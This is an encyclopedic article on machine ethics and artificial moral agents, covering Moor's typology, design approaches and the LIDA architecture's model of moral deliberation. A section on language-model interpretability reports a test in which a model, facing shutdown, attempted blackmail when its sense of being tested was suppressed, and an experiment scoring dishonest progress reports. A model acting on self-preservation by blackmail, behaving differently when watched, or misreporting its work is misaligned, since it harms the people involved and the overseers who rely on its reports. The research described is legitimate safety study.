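# Artificial moral agents: experimental systems for studying machine ethical reasoning

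## What artificial moral agents are and why researchers build them

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a program or robot designed to take moral considerations into account when it chooses an action or gives a verdict. Researchers have built such systems since the 1990s. Some are software that gives advice about cases that a person types in; others control a robot that moves around a laboratory. The field is usually called machine ethics, but also machine morality, artificial morality and computational ethics. It differs from computer ethics, which concerns how people use computers.

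"Agent" has a weaker meaning here than in moral philosophy, since an AMA need not be conscious or responsible for what it does. In *Artificial morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) describe the goal as designing artificial agents that act "as if they are moral agents". In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) put off the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical, because the engineering problem exists either way. They argue that nobody blames a toaster that catches fire, and perhaps nobody should blame an autonomous system that does harm in ignorance, but the victim is still harmed. To minimise harm, a system has to detect which of its options might cause it and choose among them accordingly.

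### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Much of the later literature relies on a classification by the philosopher James Moor, who set it out for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Examples include a digital watch that helps its owner be on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders.

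An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine, for example, checks the customer's funds, pays out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals, but it has no internal representation of honesty or theft.

An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and reasons with them. It can identify the ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor took his example from fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots consult three laws before they act. A robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm; it must obey humans, unless that would break the first law; and it must protect itself, unless that would break either of the others.

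A *full ethical agent* can do what an explicit one does and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agency was too ambitious for the time being and implicit agency not ambitious enough. He answered the objection that ethics requires consciousness or free will by arguing that a chess program has neither and still plays good chess, because it receives the right information and processes it well. He took more seriously the objection that computers lack common sense, which everyday ethics depends on heavily, and answered only that a machine might do well enough in a limited set of situations.

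The line between implicit and explicit agents is not always clear. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the essay, allowed that the difference may sometimes be only one of degree. Suppose a robot simulates its possible movements and avoids those that end with a person hurt. One observer might say that it reasons about harm, another that it minimises a number its programmers call "harm". The typology is nevertheless still in use. For example, Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

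### The moral theories that designers draw on

Under consequentialism, the rightness of an action depends on its results. Utilitarianism, the version Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill developed, measures those results in happiness or wellbeing, summed over everyone the action affects. The theory looks attractive to a programmer because it turns a moral choice into a comparison of totals.

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, is the view that some acts are obligatory or wrong for reasons other than their results. Under its best-known example, Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, a person may act only on a principle that she could will everyone to follow. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character and what an honest, brave or kind person would do. Allen and colleagues point out that a machine built on virtue ethics needs the right tendencies to react, and that abstract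 theoretical knowledge matters less.

The philosopher W. D. Ross introduced the idea of a prima facie duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch creates such a duty, and the duty to help an injured stranger on the way may override it. In engineering terms, Allen and colleagues treat an absolute duty as a hard constraint, which a program may never violate, and a prima facie duty as a soft constraint, which may give way to other goals. Ross gave no formula for weighing his duties, so anyone who programs them has to get the weights elsewhere.

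Several systems also use the trolley problem, a family of imaginary cases that began with Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In one variant, a bystander at a switch must choose. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The numbers are the same in every case, but most people would throw the switch and only a small percentage would push the man, as Wendell Wallach reports in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009).

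A program that only counted deaths would treat the two cases alike, so it would not match people's judgments. The principle of double effect is a common explanation of the difference. It permits some harms that a person foresees as a side effect of doing good, but forbids causing the same harm as a means. The worker on the side track dies as a side effect, whereas the man on the bridge is used as a means, because his body stops the trolley. Pairs of cases like these suit computer modelling because the numbers of people killed and saved stay the same while people's judgments change.

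### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design

A top-down designer starts from a moral theory or rule, works out what a computer would need to apply it, and writes the algorithms. This is hard partly because, as Allen and colleagues observe, moral principles often recommend incompatible actions or none. Asimov built his stories on this weakness. His laws do not settle what a robot should do when two people give it conflicting orders. Moor notes that the first law, applied thoroughly, might oblige a household robot to leave home and roam the world preventing harm, or to interfere with its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk.

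Comparing the consequences of two actions also takes a large amount of computation. A program needs knowledge of human psychology and of how actions change the world, and some way to estimate whether its initial information is sufficient. *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (Wallach, Franklin and Allen, 2010) classes this as a version of the frame problem, the long-standing difficulty in artificial intelligence of finding the facts relevant to a decision without examining every fact.

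Wallach and Allen concluded in *Moral Machines* (2009) that top-down ethical theorising was computationally unworkable for real-time decisions. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* counters with a working program. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2007) found that trolley judgements largely shared across diverse populations were consistent with the principle of double effect. They implemented that principle in logic programming, in which a computer derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules. Their program can also produce reasons that people can follow, which the reviewer counts as an ethical advantage of the top-down approach.

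The counter-example is a good one, but it answers only part of the objection. A robot in a busy street has to discover what is relevant, while a program given a trolley case is told the options, victims and outcomes. Even consequentialism becomes practical when the setting is narrow enough. The Robohub article *How ethical is your ethical robot?* says that engineers can build a robot with consequentialist ethics, and that it is much harder to see how to build one based on duties or virtues.

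A bottom-up designer lets moral behaviour emerge from learning or evolution. The system might try various actions and receive a reward for the praiseworthy ones, or a genetic algorithm might copy and vary the programs that score best. A moral theory, if one is used, defines the task but not the method. In 2009 Wallach judged that learning algorithms were far from matching what very young children can do, but that was well before large language models, which learn a great deal from human text about how people discuss morality. A worry raised by Allen and colleagues holds up better: upbringing does not reliably produce good people, so there is little reason to assume that a comparable process would reliably produce good machines. A learned disposition is also harder to inspect than a written rule.

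Hybrid designs combine the two, typically by using learned responses to generate possible actions and stated principles to check them. Wallach and colleagues expected that such systems would eventually be needed, and offered LIDA, a computer model of the whole mind, as a framework that could accommodate one. They also thought that moral machines would need abilities beyond reasoning, including emotional intelligence and an understanding of what people believe and want. The difficulty peculiar to hybrids is that their designers have to specify exactly how the learned and stated parts interact, including which prevails when they conflict.

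### Two aims

Some researchers build AMAs to make machines behave acceptably. Colin Allen and colleagues began with the driverless trains already running at airports and in several metro systems. Hundreds of engineers may contribute to a modern machine, and often none of them can predict how the whole will respond to a new situation. Its designers therefore cannot specify the right response to every case in advance, so the machine needs some way to assess its options itself. Allen gave the example of a petrol pump that refused his credit card because a distant computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious. The stakes were low, but they would be much higher if an automated medical system refused somebody an operation.

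Other researchers build artificial moral agents to study how people make moral judgments. If a psychologist proposes that people reach these judgments by certain steps, a programmer can code those steps, run the program on a set of cases and compare its output with people's answers. Wallach and colleagues call the chance to test computational theories of human faculties a central fascination of artificial intelligence research.

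Researchers combine these two motives differently. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), eight machine ethicists and commentators give their reasons. The roboticist Alan Winfield treats the work as science. He asks whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all, and doubts that it is wise to use AMAs in the real world. Adam Poulsen wants care robots that adjust to each patient's values. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, hope both to ensure that autonomous systems behave ethically and to advance the study of ethics. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) challenges the whole field on whether anyone should build such machines.

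The two aims can conflict, because a machine may behave impeccably using a method that no human uses, and an accurate model of human judgement should reproduce human mistakes. The Moral Turing Test, which Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed in 2000, runs into this problem. A judge reads pairs of descriptions, one of a human's action and one of a machine's, with identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. The three researchers noted that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard for a machine.

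The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews has similar reasons for doubting that practical robots should copy human ethics. A special-purpose machine can use a narrower code, such as the agreed rules of war for a military robot. A robot is also expendable, so it does not have a soldier's right of self-defence.

In *Epilogue—(Ro)bot Minds and Human Ethics*, the closing chapter of *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) discuss how designing artificial moral agents feeds back into the understanding of humans as moral agents and of ethics itself. In his article of the same year, Wallach calls the building of moral machines "a platform for the experimental investigation of decision-making and ethics". Roughly, the argument is that a philosopher can write that an agent should weigh the consequences, and rely on the reader to know how people notice that a situation is a moral one, read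 another person's intentions or decide that they have weighed things long enough. A programmer has to supply a mechanism for each of these, or the system does not work. Wallach quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that in philosophers' thought experiments "the sun always shines, the batteries never go dead".

This is a persuasive account of how gaps come to light, but it explains less well how to fill them, since a programmer may use any method that works. A running program shows that its theory is complete enough to execute, but showing that people reason the same way requires data about people. Even a perfect match with human judgement would not establish that the judgement is right. Wallach acknowledges this last point, which he traces to David Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is".

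### A short history

The phrase "machine ethics" dates from 1987, when Mitchell Waldrop used it in his *AI Magazine* article "A Question of Responsibility". He argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it, so there ought to be a theory and practice of machine ethics. Peter Danielson's *Artificial Morality* followed in 1992, with "virtuous robots" that played games against one another inside a computer. The term "artificial moral agent" had appeared in print by 2000, in the title of the paper by Allen, Varner and Zinser, although Poulsen and colleagues credit it to the 2009 book.

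Researchers first met to discuss how to implement ethics in autonomous systems at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in the autumn of 2005. According to Allen and colleagues, the presentations included a learning model for informed consent based on prima facie duties, a way to mechanise deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), a neural network that evaluated ethical decisions, and a tool that used cases to analyse rules. *Moral Machines* came out in 2009, and in 2011 the Andersons published *Machine Ethics*, a collection of essays that grew out of the symposium. The machines themselves progressed more slowly. In 2010 Wallach and colleagues called the existing experimental systems "rudimentary" and wrote that no computer could yet make sophisticated moral decisions.

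### Four questions for comparing the systems

Because the systems differ so much in method and purpose, no single score can rank them. Four questions make them easier to compare.

- **What did the researchers build, and what did they only design?** Papers in this field pass easily from what a program does to what it would do once somebody finished it.
- **Who supplied the moral verdicts?** Most systems depend at some point on reference judgements, the human verdicts against which researchers train or score them. These may come from professional ethicists, from a review board or from the public, and the choice affects what the system can learn.
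- **What did the researchers test?** A program may have faced only the handful of cases that its designers had in mind when they wrote it, or it may have faced new ones.
- **Against what did they test it?** Moor described two methods: compare the machine's decisions with those of humans, or ask the machine to justify its decisions and assess the justifications. He thought the justifications would be the more credible evidence, because humans so often disagree about the decisions.

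## LIDA: how a model of the mind selects an action

LIDA is a model of human cognition, part of which runs as software, that Stan Franklin and his colleagues developed at the University of Memphis. It covers perception, memory, attention, learning and choosing what to do next. Wallach and his colleagues, including Franklin, argue that people make many of their moral decisions with the same mental mechanisms they use for every other decision. How LIDA would handle a moral dilemma therefore depends on how it ordinarily selects an action.

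### Global workspace theory

LIDA's central idea comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars published in 1988. According to the theory, the nervous system consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel, nearly all of them unconscious. One recognises faces, for example, and another keeps the body upright. Groups of these processes, called coalitions, compete for attention. The winning coalition occupies the global workspace, and its content goes out to all the other processes at once. That content is what the person is conscious of at that moment. Baars compared the arrangement to a theatre in which a spotlight lights one spot on the stage and leaves the rest of the house dark.

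The broadcast sends information to every process so that any process that can use it is able to respond. A smell of smoke, for example, might matter to the processes that control walking, retrieve memories of earlier fires or produce speech, and it would be hard to wire every such connection in advance.

This explains what consciousness does but leaves open why it feels like anything to be conscious. In *LIDA*, the fullest description of the model, Franklin, Madl and colleagues (2014) likewise make no claim about subjective experience. They call a LIDA agent "conscious" of something only in the sense that the system has broadcast it.

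### From IDA to LIDA

LIDA's predecessor was IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, a program that automated the US Navy's work of finding sailors new postings when their tours of duty ended. This work included exchanging unstructured e-mails with people. IDA's designers crafted it by hand for that job. The L in LIDA stands for "learning", the later model's main addition.

LIDA is the name of both a theory of the mind and a Java software framework that implements part of that theory. Franklin and colleagues use different subscripts for the two throughout their paper so that readers can tell what has been implemented from what is only planned.

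### One cognitive cycle

A LIDA agent runs through a continual series of cognitive cycles. In each one it interprets its surroundings, attends to some part of them and selects an action. More complicated mental work, such as planning a journey, takes many cycles. Suppose a LIDA agent is driving a car and a ball rolls out from between two parked vans.

The scene first enters sensory memory, where simple detectors respond to features such as colour. The detectors pass activation to perceptual associative memory, which stores everything the agent can recognise. Activation is a number that represents how relevant something is at the moment. Perceptual associative memory is a network of nodes, which stand for things such as objects, categories and events, and links, which represent the relations between them. If the nodes for "ball" and "road" receive enough activation, they enter the workspace.

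The agent assembles a model of its current situation in the workspace. This is separate from the global workspace, and its contents are still unconscious. The newly recognised items cue two further memory systems. Transient episodic memory holds events for a few hours or a day at most, while declarative memory holds older events and general facts. In this case the cue might retrieve the fact that children run after balls.

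Small, single-purpose programs called codelets then fit the pieces together. Each structure-building codelet monitors the workspace for the ingredients of one kind of structure and builds that structure when they are present. One might connect the ball to a child who is not yet visible.

The resulting model usually contains more than the agent can process at once. Attention codelets, each specialized for a particular kind of content, gather material from the model into coalitions and bring these into the global workspace, where the most salient coalition wins. A coalition can be salient because its content is urgent, new, threatening or promising. If the coalition about the ball and the child wins, LIDA broadcasts its content to the rest of the system.

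The main recipient of the broadcast is procedural memory, a store of schemes. Each scheme consists of a context, an action and an expected result, with an activation that estimates how likely the action is to produce the result in that context. For example, the context might be an obstacle in the road, the action braking and the result a stationary car. Every scheme whose context matches the broadcast well enough produces a copy of itself, with the details of the present case filled in. The action-selection mechanism chooses one of these copies. Sensory-motor memory then supplies and executes the motor plan, which determines how hard to press the pedal. As the car slows down, the scene changes and new input arrives.

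The agent also learns from the broadcast. While the agent acts, the broadcast content updates its memories by adding new items and strengthening old ones. Franklin and colleagues call their policy "profligacy", since the model adds new items on the slightest justification and lets them decay if nothing reinforces them.

Each LIDA cycle takes roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds. The cycles overlap, so one may be interpreting new input while the previous one is still selecting an action. This could allow five to ten cycles a second, instead of the three to five possible if each had to finish before the next began. Only the broadcasts have to stay in sequence, because consciousness presents a single coherent picture of the world.

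Franklin and colleagues derived these figures from neuroscience. They allow about 30 milliseconds for the simplest visual detectors, 100 for recognition and 200 to 280 for content to become conscious. The last figure depends on the assumption that conscious perception involves synchronised oscillations in the brain, for which they claim only "some evidence". They also call their matching of LIDA's modules to brain areas tentative, and say they have no data yet to support it. The neural evidence makes the timings plausible, but does not yet establish that human thought runs in cycles of this kind.

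### Feelings as motivation

The agent also needs a motive to brake rather than drive on. Many artificial agents get such motives from built-in drives, often rules that trigger an action under a stated condition. LIDA has no built-in drives, and all its motivation comes from feelings.

In LIDA, a feeling, such as thirst or relief at taking a breath, is a node in perceptual associative memory. Each node has a fixed valence, positive or negative, and its activation represents the feeling's current strength. An emotion is a feeling with cognitive content, such as fear of an approaching truck or shame at a remark.

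Appraisal codelets attach emotions to events based on how relevant an event is, what it implies for the agent's goals and how well the agent could cope with it. They also assess how well the event meets the agent's own standards and those of its social group, which is how the model could include moral norms.

Feelings influence the cycle in several places. They help retrieve memories that involve similar feelings, and they add activation to any coalition they belong to. After a broadcast, they add activation to schemes that have the same feeling in their context. Fear for the child would therefore make the ball more likely to win the agent's attention, and would then favour the scheme for braking. Stronger feelings produce stronger learning up to a point, beyond which arousal interferes with it.

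This design is meant to make the agent flexible. An agent that fears one thing can extend the fear to similar things, and an agent that feels hunger can learn many ways to satisfy it. With fixed rules, a programmer would have to specify what to eat and when, and nobody can write all the rules needed for a complex environment. The argument is reasonable, but nobody had tested it in LIDA by 2014, because feelings and appraisal existed only in the conceptual model.

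### Four ways of selecting an action

Franklin and colleagues distinguish four kinds of action selection, with examples from driving. Turning left at a familiar junction is *consciously mediated*. The driver is conscious of the cross street but most likely chooses to turn unconsciously. This happens in a single cycle, as described above, where the broadcast supplies information and an unconscious mechanism chooses the action.

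Small steering corrections on a straight, quiet road are *automatized*, meaning that each action triggers the next without needing conscious information. If another car suddenly cuts in, an *alarm* mechanism selects the response, and the driver may start braking before she is aware of the danger.

Planning a route to the airport is *volitional*, or deliberate. The driver considers the options consciously, which takes many cycles. LIDA's account of this process comes from William James, who described it in 1890 as a kind of debate. In an example from Franklin and colleagues, a thirsty person thinks of orange juice, objects that it is too sweet, thinks of beer, objects that it is too early in the day, and then recalls that juice is more nutritious. No further objection comes to mind, so she drinks the juice.

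In LIDA, attention codelets act as proposers, objectors and supporters. An idea becomes conscious when its codelet wins the competition for a broadcast. A proposal that meets no objection leads to action. To keep the debate from going on forever, the model can weaken a proposer each time its idea becomes conscious, allow less time after each restart, or have a separate process monitor the debate and choose an alternative if it lasts too long.

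The distinction matters for ethics because people also act well or badly without deliberating. For Wallach and colleagues, ethical behaviour includes quick, habitual responses that express a person's values. They suggest that LIDA could model these responses as consciously mediated choices made in a single cycle.

### What was built and how it was tested

Much of this had not been programmed when Franklin and colleagues reviewed their progress in 2014, less than two years after the first release of the software framework. IDA had implemented all four kinds of action selection, but LIDA had to implement them again on a new basis.

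| Part of the model | State in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Perceptual memory, workspace, competition and broadcast | Running |
| Episodic and procedural memory | Running |
| Consciously mediated selection, execution of actions | Running |
| Automatized, alarm and volitional selection | Worked in IDA; under development for LIDA |
| Feelings and appraisal | Design only |
| Episodic learning | Implemented, but not checked against human data |
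| Procedural learning | Implemented before the framework, not yet part of it |
| Perceptual learning | In progress, in an agent modelled on an infant vervet monkey |
| Language | No model |

The group had also built four agents to repeat psychological experiments. The simplest pressed a button when a light turned green. Its cycle averaged 283 milliseconds over 30 runs, compared with about 200 for human adults. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people are faster because they anticipate the signal, which LIDA could not yet do. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

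Another agent repeated a 1968 experiment by the psychologist Allport testing whether consciousness consists of separate snapshots. A line jumps upward through twelve positions on a screen, the screen goes blank for the same length of time, and the sequence repeats. When it runs fast enough, people see twelve stationary lines flickering together. If consciousness came in separate snapshots, the movement should disappear at two different speeds, one double the other, depending on whether the display was speeding up or slowing down. Allport found no significant difference between the two speeds and rejected the snapshot theory.

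LIDA's broadcasts are discrete, but the agent also stopped detecting movement at a single cycle time, 96 milliseconds, because content from one broadcast can persist into the next. Discrete moments are therefore compatible with Allport's finding as long as their contents can overlap, although the simulation cannot show that human consciousness works this way.

The other two agents dealt with attention. In one task, a coloured cue appeared on the left or right of a screen, followed by a target on the same side or the opposite one. Both the agent and the human participants responded in about 360 milliseconds when the sides matched and 380 when they differed. The explanation for LIDA's faster response to matching sides would be that the cue had already called up the right scheme. The last agent reproduced the attentional blink, in which people often miss a second target that appears 200 to 500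 milliseconds after the first.

Franklin and colleagues hope to find one set of internal timings that reproduces many different experiments without adjustment, which would be strong evidence for the model. Four experiments are a modest start compared with the roughly 30 years of simulations done with ACT-R, an older cognitive architecture. The programmers also did some of the work that a complete LIDA would have to do itself, such as giving the Allport agent its twelve line positions and two possible responses. Most importantly, the tests concerned the timing of perception and attention and did not involve feelings, deliberation or moral choice, so they do not directly support the parts of LIDA that moral decisions would rely on most.

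### Other models of the workspace

Wallach and colleagues name two other teams that have turned parts of Baars's theory into computational models, one led by Stanislas Dehaene and the other by Murray Shanahan. Dehaene's model describes the brain itself. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that it locates the workspace in a network of neurons with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. When a stimulus becomes conscious, activity in this network rises suddenly after about 250 milliseconds and sustains itself, an effect they call ignition. A stimulus too weak to become conscious produces only a local wave that dies away.

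LIDA, by contrast, describes mental functions without trying to reproduce the neurons that carry them out. Shanahan's team applied the theory to robots. Franklin and colleagues comment that neither model is a complete cognitive architecture, meaning a design for a whole mind.

### A workspace in language models

LIDA's designers deliberately built a global workspace into their model. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that something similar had emerged through training in the company's Claude language models. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It processes each token through a series of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers called the activation vector represents what the network has computed so far.

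Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of that vector that the model could put into words. For each layer ℓ they calculated a matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and text position t, and h_final,t′ is the vector at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The matrix gives the average effect, over a thousand varied texts, of a small change in the first vector on the second. Combining the matrix with the model's final step, which turns vectors into scores for tokens, gives a ranked list of words that the current vector makes the model inclined to produce, now or later. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens and the representations it picks out the J-space.

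The researchers then altered these representations to see what would change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although it is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" representation with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the predicted new answer 70 per cent of the time.

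A single swap could also affect many tasks, as one would expect of a broadcast. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76, and in 101 when its strength was doubled.

Routine processing hardly depended on the J-space. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but kept writing fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active J-space representations over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected results on multiple-choice tests. Anthropic says in its summary that the model lost its "higher-order cognitive functions", which is rather too strong, since the model held up much better on mathematical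 problems when it could write out the steps.

Dehaene and his co-author, the neurologist Lionel Naccache, consider the finding a landmark but list ways the model differs from the brain. A language model has no loops that sustain activity within a single pass through its layers, and they think ignition has yet to be fully demonstrated, although later tests point towards it. In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness are more cautious. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations but want more evidence that these form a unified workspace.

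Even if they do, it would not follow that the model reasons morally, because a workspace makes any kind of information available for flexible use. In one of the tests by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 plays an e-mail assistant and reads messages revealing that an executive who intends to shut it down is having an affair. During the reading, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional", which suggest that the model had represented the scenario as a test. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 when the researchers suppressed the representations of fakery. It still refused in most of the altered runs, often giving ethical reasons, but its good behaviour had evidently depended partly on something other than ethics.

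In a further experiment, closer to morality, the researchers trained a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruption on 27 cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on progress. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the J-space. When the researchers suppressed 176 representations of this kind, the score rose to 0.22.

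Moral concepts in the workspace can therefore change what a model does, but how they do so is much less clear. The lens lists active concepts but not the relations between them, so it cannot show whether the model weighed honesty against a competing consideration or whether the concept of honesty simply made candid wording more likely.

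## LIDA: how it would work through a moral dilemma

LIDA's designers have proposed a single mechanism for weighing one consideration against another, whether the agent is choosing a drink or resisting the temptation to steal. In their 2010 paper on moral decision making, Wallach and colleagues apply it to an office worker who would like to copy her company's software onto her home computer.

Wallach and colleagues argue that general cognitive mechanisms can produce many moral decisions. If so, a moral agent does not need a separate moral faculty for those decisions. Other researchers had tended to emphasise one mechanism, such as reasoning, sentiment, intuition or an innate moral grammar. Wallach and colleagues think that many mechanisms contribute and that the neglected problem is how these work together. They accept that some kinds of moral decision may need further mechanisms, but do not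 describe any.

A LIDA agent's task is to take account of as much ethically relevant information as it can in the time it has. It is not meant to be a perfect utilitarian or a perfect follower of duties. Designing the agent involves six questions: how it acquires values, how it represents rules, what makes it pause to deliberate, what ends the deliberation, how it simulates the results of an action, and how it learns from the actual results.

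### Values and rules

A LIDA agent's values begin as associations between feelings and the things it perceives. When the agent perceives a person, object or situation and has a strong feeling in the same cognitive cycle, it may link the two in perceptual memory. The link soon fades unless the agent attends to it, and it grows stronger each time the agent attends to it again. An agent that repeatedly felt ashamed after taking other people's things would come to attach a negative value to doing so.

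Values of this kind can be bad. Wallach and colleagues give the example of prejudice, which arises when an agent automatically associates negative feelings with people outside its own group. The agent therefore needs some top-down influence to strengthen its better tendencies and weaken its worse ones. They also leave open whether a number representing shame could affect an agent's decisions in all the ways that bodily felt shame affects a person's.

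LIDA keeps rules in semantic memory, the part of declarative memory that holds general facts. A rule such as "thou shalt not steal" consists of nodes and links, like everything else the agent knows, and has no special control over behaviour. It affects a deliberation only if something in the situation cues it and it then wins the competition for consciousness.

### Deliberating about the software

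The office worker is used to Adobe Photoshop, which her company licenses, and feels an urge to install it on her Mac at home. LIDA's proposers, objectors and supporters then debate whether she should do so.

Deliberation begins when a proposer codelet wins the competition for the global workspace, which makes the idea of copying the program conscious. The broadcast activates a deliberation scheme in procedural memory. Its first action writes the proposal into the workspace, where other processes can respond to it, and creates a timekeeper codelet, which starts a timer.

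The proposal now cues the agent's memory. The agent already associates copying with stealing, so it retrieves the rule against stealing. An objector codelet combines the rule and the proposal into a coalition that roughly means "copying Photoshop would be theft." When this coalition wins a later broadcast, the objection becomes conscious, and the timer stops and resets.

A supporter may then introduce the point that she would use the program for work that benefits the company. This restarts the timer. Another objector introduces the personal projects she would also use it for, and another supporter counters that most of the work would still be for the company. Both supporters and objectors can invoke rules.

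If no objection to the proposal arises before the timer runs out, LIDA activates a scheme for carrying it out. The scheme receives so much activation that only a crisis or an alarm is likely to prevent the action.

The deliberation becomes moral early on, when the proposal to copy the program retrieves the rule against stealing. Wallach and colleagues assume this association. An agent without it could perform every other step correctly and install the program without raising an objection. Their account therefore explains how a moral objection stops an action better than it explains how an agent recognises that there is something to object to.

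Wallach and colleagues partly acknowledge this gap. Designers would have to create attention codelets that respond to morally relevant information, and they do not know whether these would differ from codelets that look for concrete facts. They expect some to monitor the faces and voices of people affected by the agent's actions. Designers can keep adding codelets, so they do not need a complete list of moral considerations at the start. But each new kind of consideration needs a codelet that can detect it, and nobody had shown how to write one for something like unfairness or betrayal.

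### How the deliberation ends

LIDA has three guards against an endless debate. The activation of proposers, objectors and supporters fades, a timekeeper allows less time after each restart, and a metacognitive process, which monitors the agent's own thinking, can end the debate early. Nobody had implemented the metacognitive process by 2010.

A run with invented numbers shows how fading and impatience interact. The desire to copy the software begins with an activation of 0.9 and the rule against stealing with 0.6. Each loses 0.1 whenever it becomes conscious. Unrelated thoughts, such as thoughts about lunch, also compete for attention and have a constant activation of 0.45. The timer starts at four cycles, and each restart is one cycle shorter. To keep the run simple, there are no supporters. The proposer competes only when no proposal is standing, and the objector only when one is. The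 table gives the values at the end of each cycle.

| Cycle | What becomes conscious | Desire | Rule | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposal to copy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 2 | Objection: it is stealing | 0.8 | 0.5 | Stopped |
| 3 | Proposal to copy | 0.7 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | Objection: it is stealing | 0.7 | 0.4 | Stopped |
| 5 | Proposal to copy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 6 | Lunch | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 7 | Lunch | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

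The rule stops the proposal twice. By the sixth cycle the rule is too weak to compete with thoughts of lunch, so the timer runs out and the worker copies the software. At LIDA's rate of five to ten cycles a second, the debate takes about a second. The objection faded before the proposal did, without the worker answering it or finding a reason to think it was mistaken.

If the two starting values are swapped, the proposal becomes conscious twice, meets an objection each time, and is then too weak to return, so the rule prevails.

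If the proposal and the objection both start at 0.9, they alternate for eight cycles. When the proposal returns in the ninth, the timer has shrunk to zero, so the proposal passes immediately, even though the objection is still strong enough to win another broadcast. A timer that loses a whole cycle at each restart exaggerates this effect, but one that shrank more slowly would also make it easier for a proposal to pass. The agent refrains only if its proposals fade or if leaving the software alone becomes a proposal itself.

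Wallach and colleagues accept that the agent may decide before it has dealt with every objection. They observe that moral deliberation seldom overcomes every objection even when there is plenty of time. Their design includes an attention codelet that grows stronger as a deadline approaches and further shortens the timer. They also expect strong rules to lead the agent to new proposals as well as block bad ones. If the rule against stealing outlasts the urge to copy Photoshop, the agent has to propose something that respects the rule, such as asking the company for a second licence.

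They say explicitly that a LIDA agent may act on strongly reinforced impulses without considering anyone else's needs, as the first run illustrates, and for this reason they call the model itself "morally neutral". It describes how considerations compete but leaves open how much each should count. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, suggest that a constraint such as the one against killing could gain high activation through links to shame or fear. They say an agent would need experience comparable to that of a young adult learning to be considerate.

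Whether this neutrality is a fault depends on the model's purpose. People talk themselves into things they know are wrong, so a model of human decision making should be able to reproduce this. The neutrality is more worrying if the goal is a safe machine, because every rule in LIDA, including the rule against killing, is a soft constraint that a strong enough desire combined with a short deadline could in principle override.

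### From deliberation to habit

In LIDA, deliberation generally starts when the agent meets an unfamiliar situation, which holds its attention and gives proposals and objections time to arise. A situation that fits an existing habit triggers a response within one cycle, just as people do not debate with themselves every time they could steal something.

A rule that comes up often enough can become automatic. The agent learns each time the rule becomes conscious, and after many similar cases it may form a new node for a more specific rule, such as not copying software without a licence. The node gradually acquires links to negative feelings. When the worker next has a chance to copy a program, this node becomes part of how she perceives the situation and inhibits the proposers before they can suggest copying, so the idea no longer occurs to her.

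Copying software when the licence permits it can also become a habit. Some licences let the same person install a program both at work and at home. Once the agent has deliberated about such a case and allowed the copying, it can learn a scheme whose context is this kind of licence. After enough repetition, it copies the software in a single cycle, without debate. Wallach and colleagues require at least one deliberate decision before the agent can learn such a scheme.

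This requirement gives less protection than it might seem. A deliberation can end because the objection has faded, as in the invented run, and the agent could then turn the wrong decision into a habit by the same process. When tempted later, the agent would not deliberate again, because the situation would no longer be new.

### Imagining and checking the results

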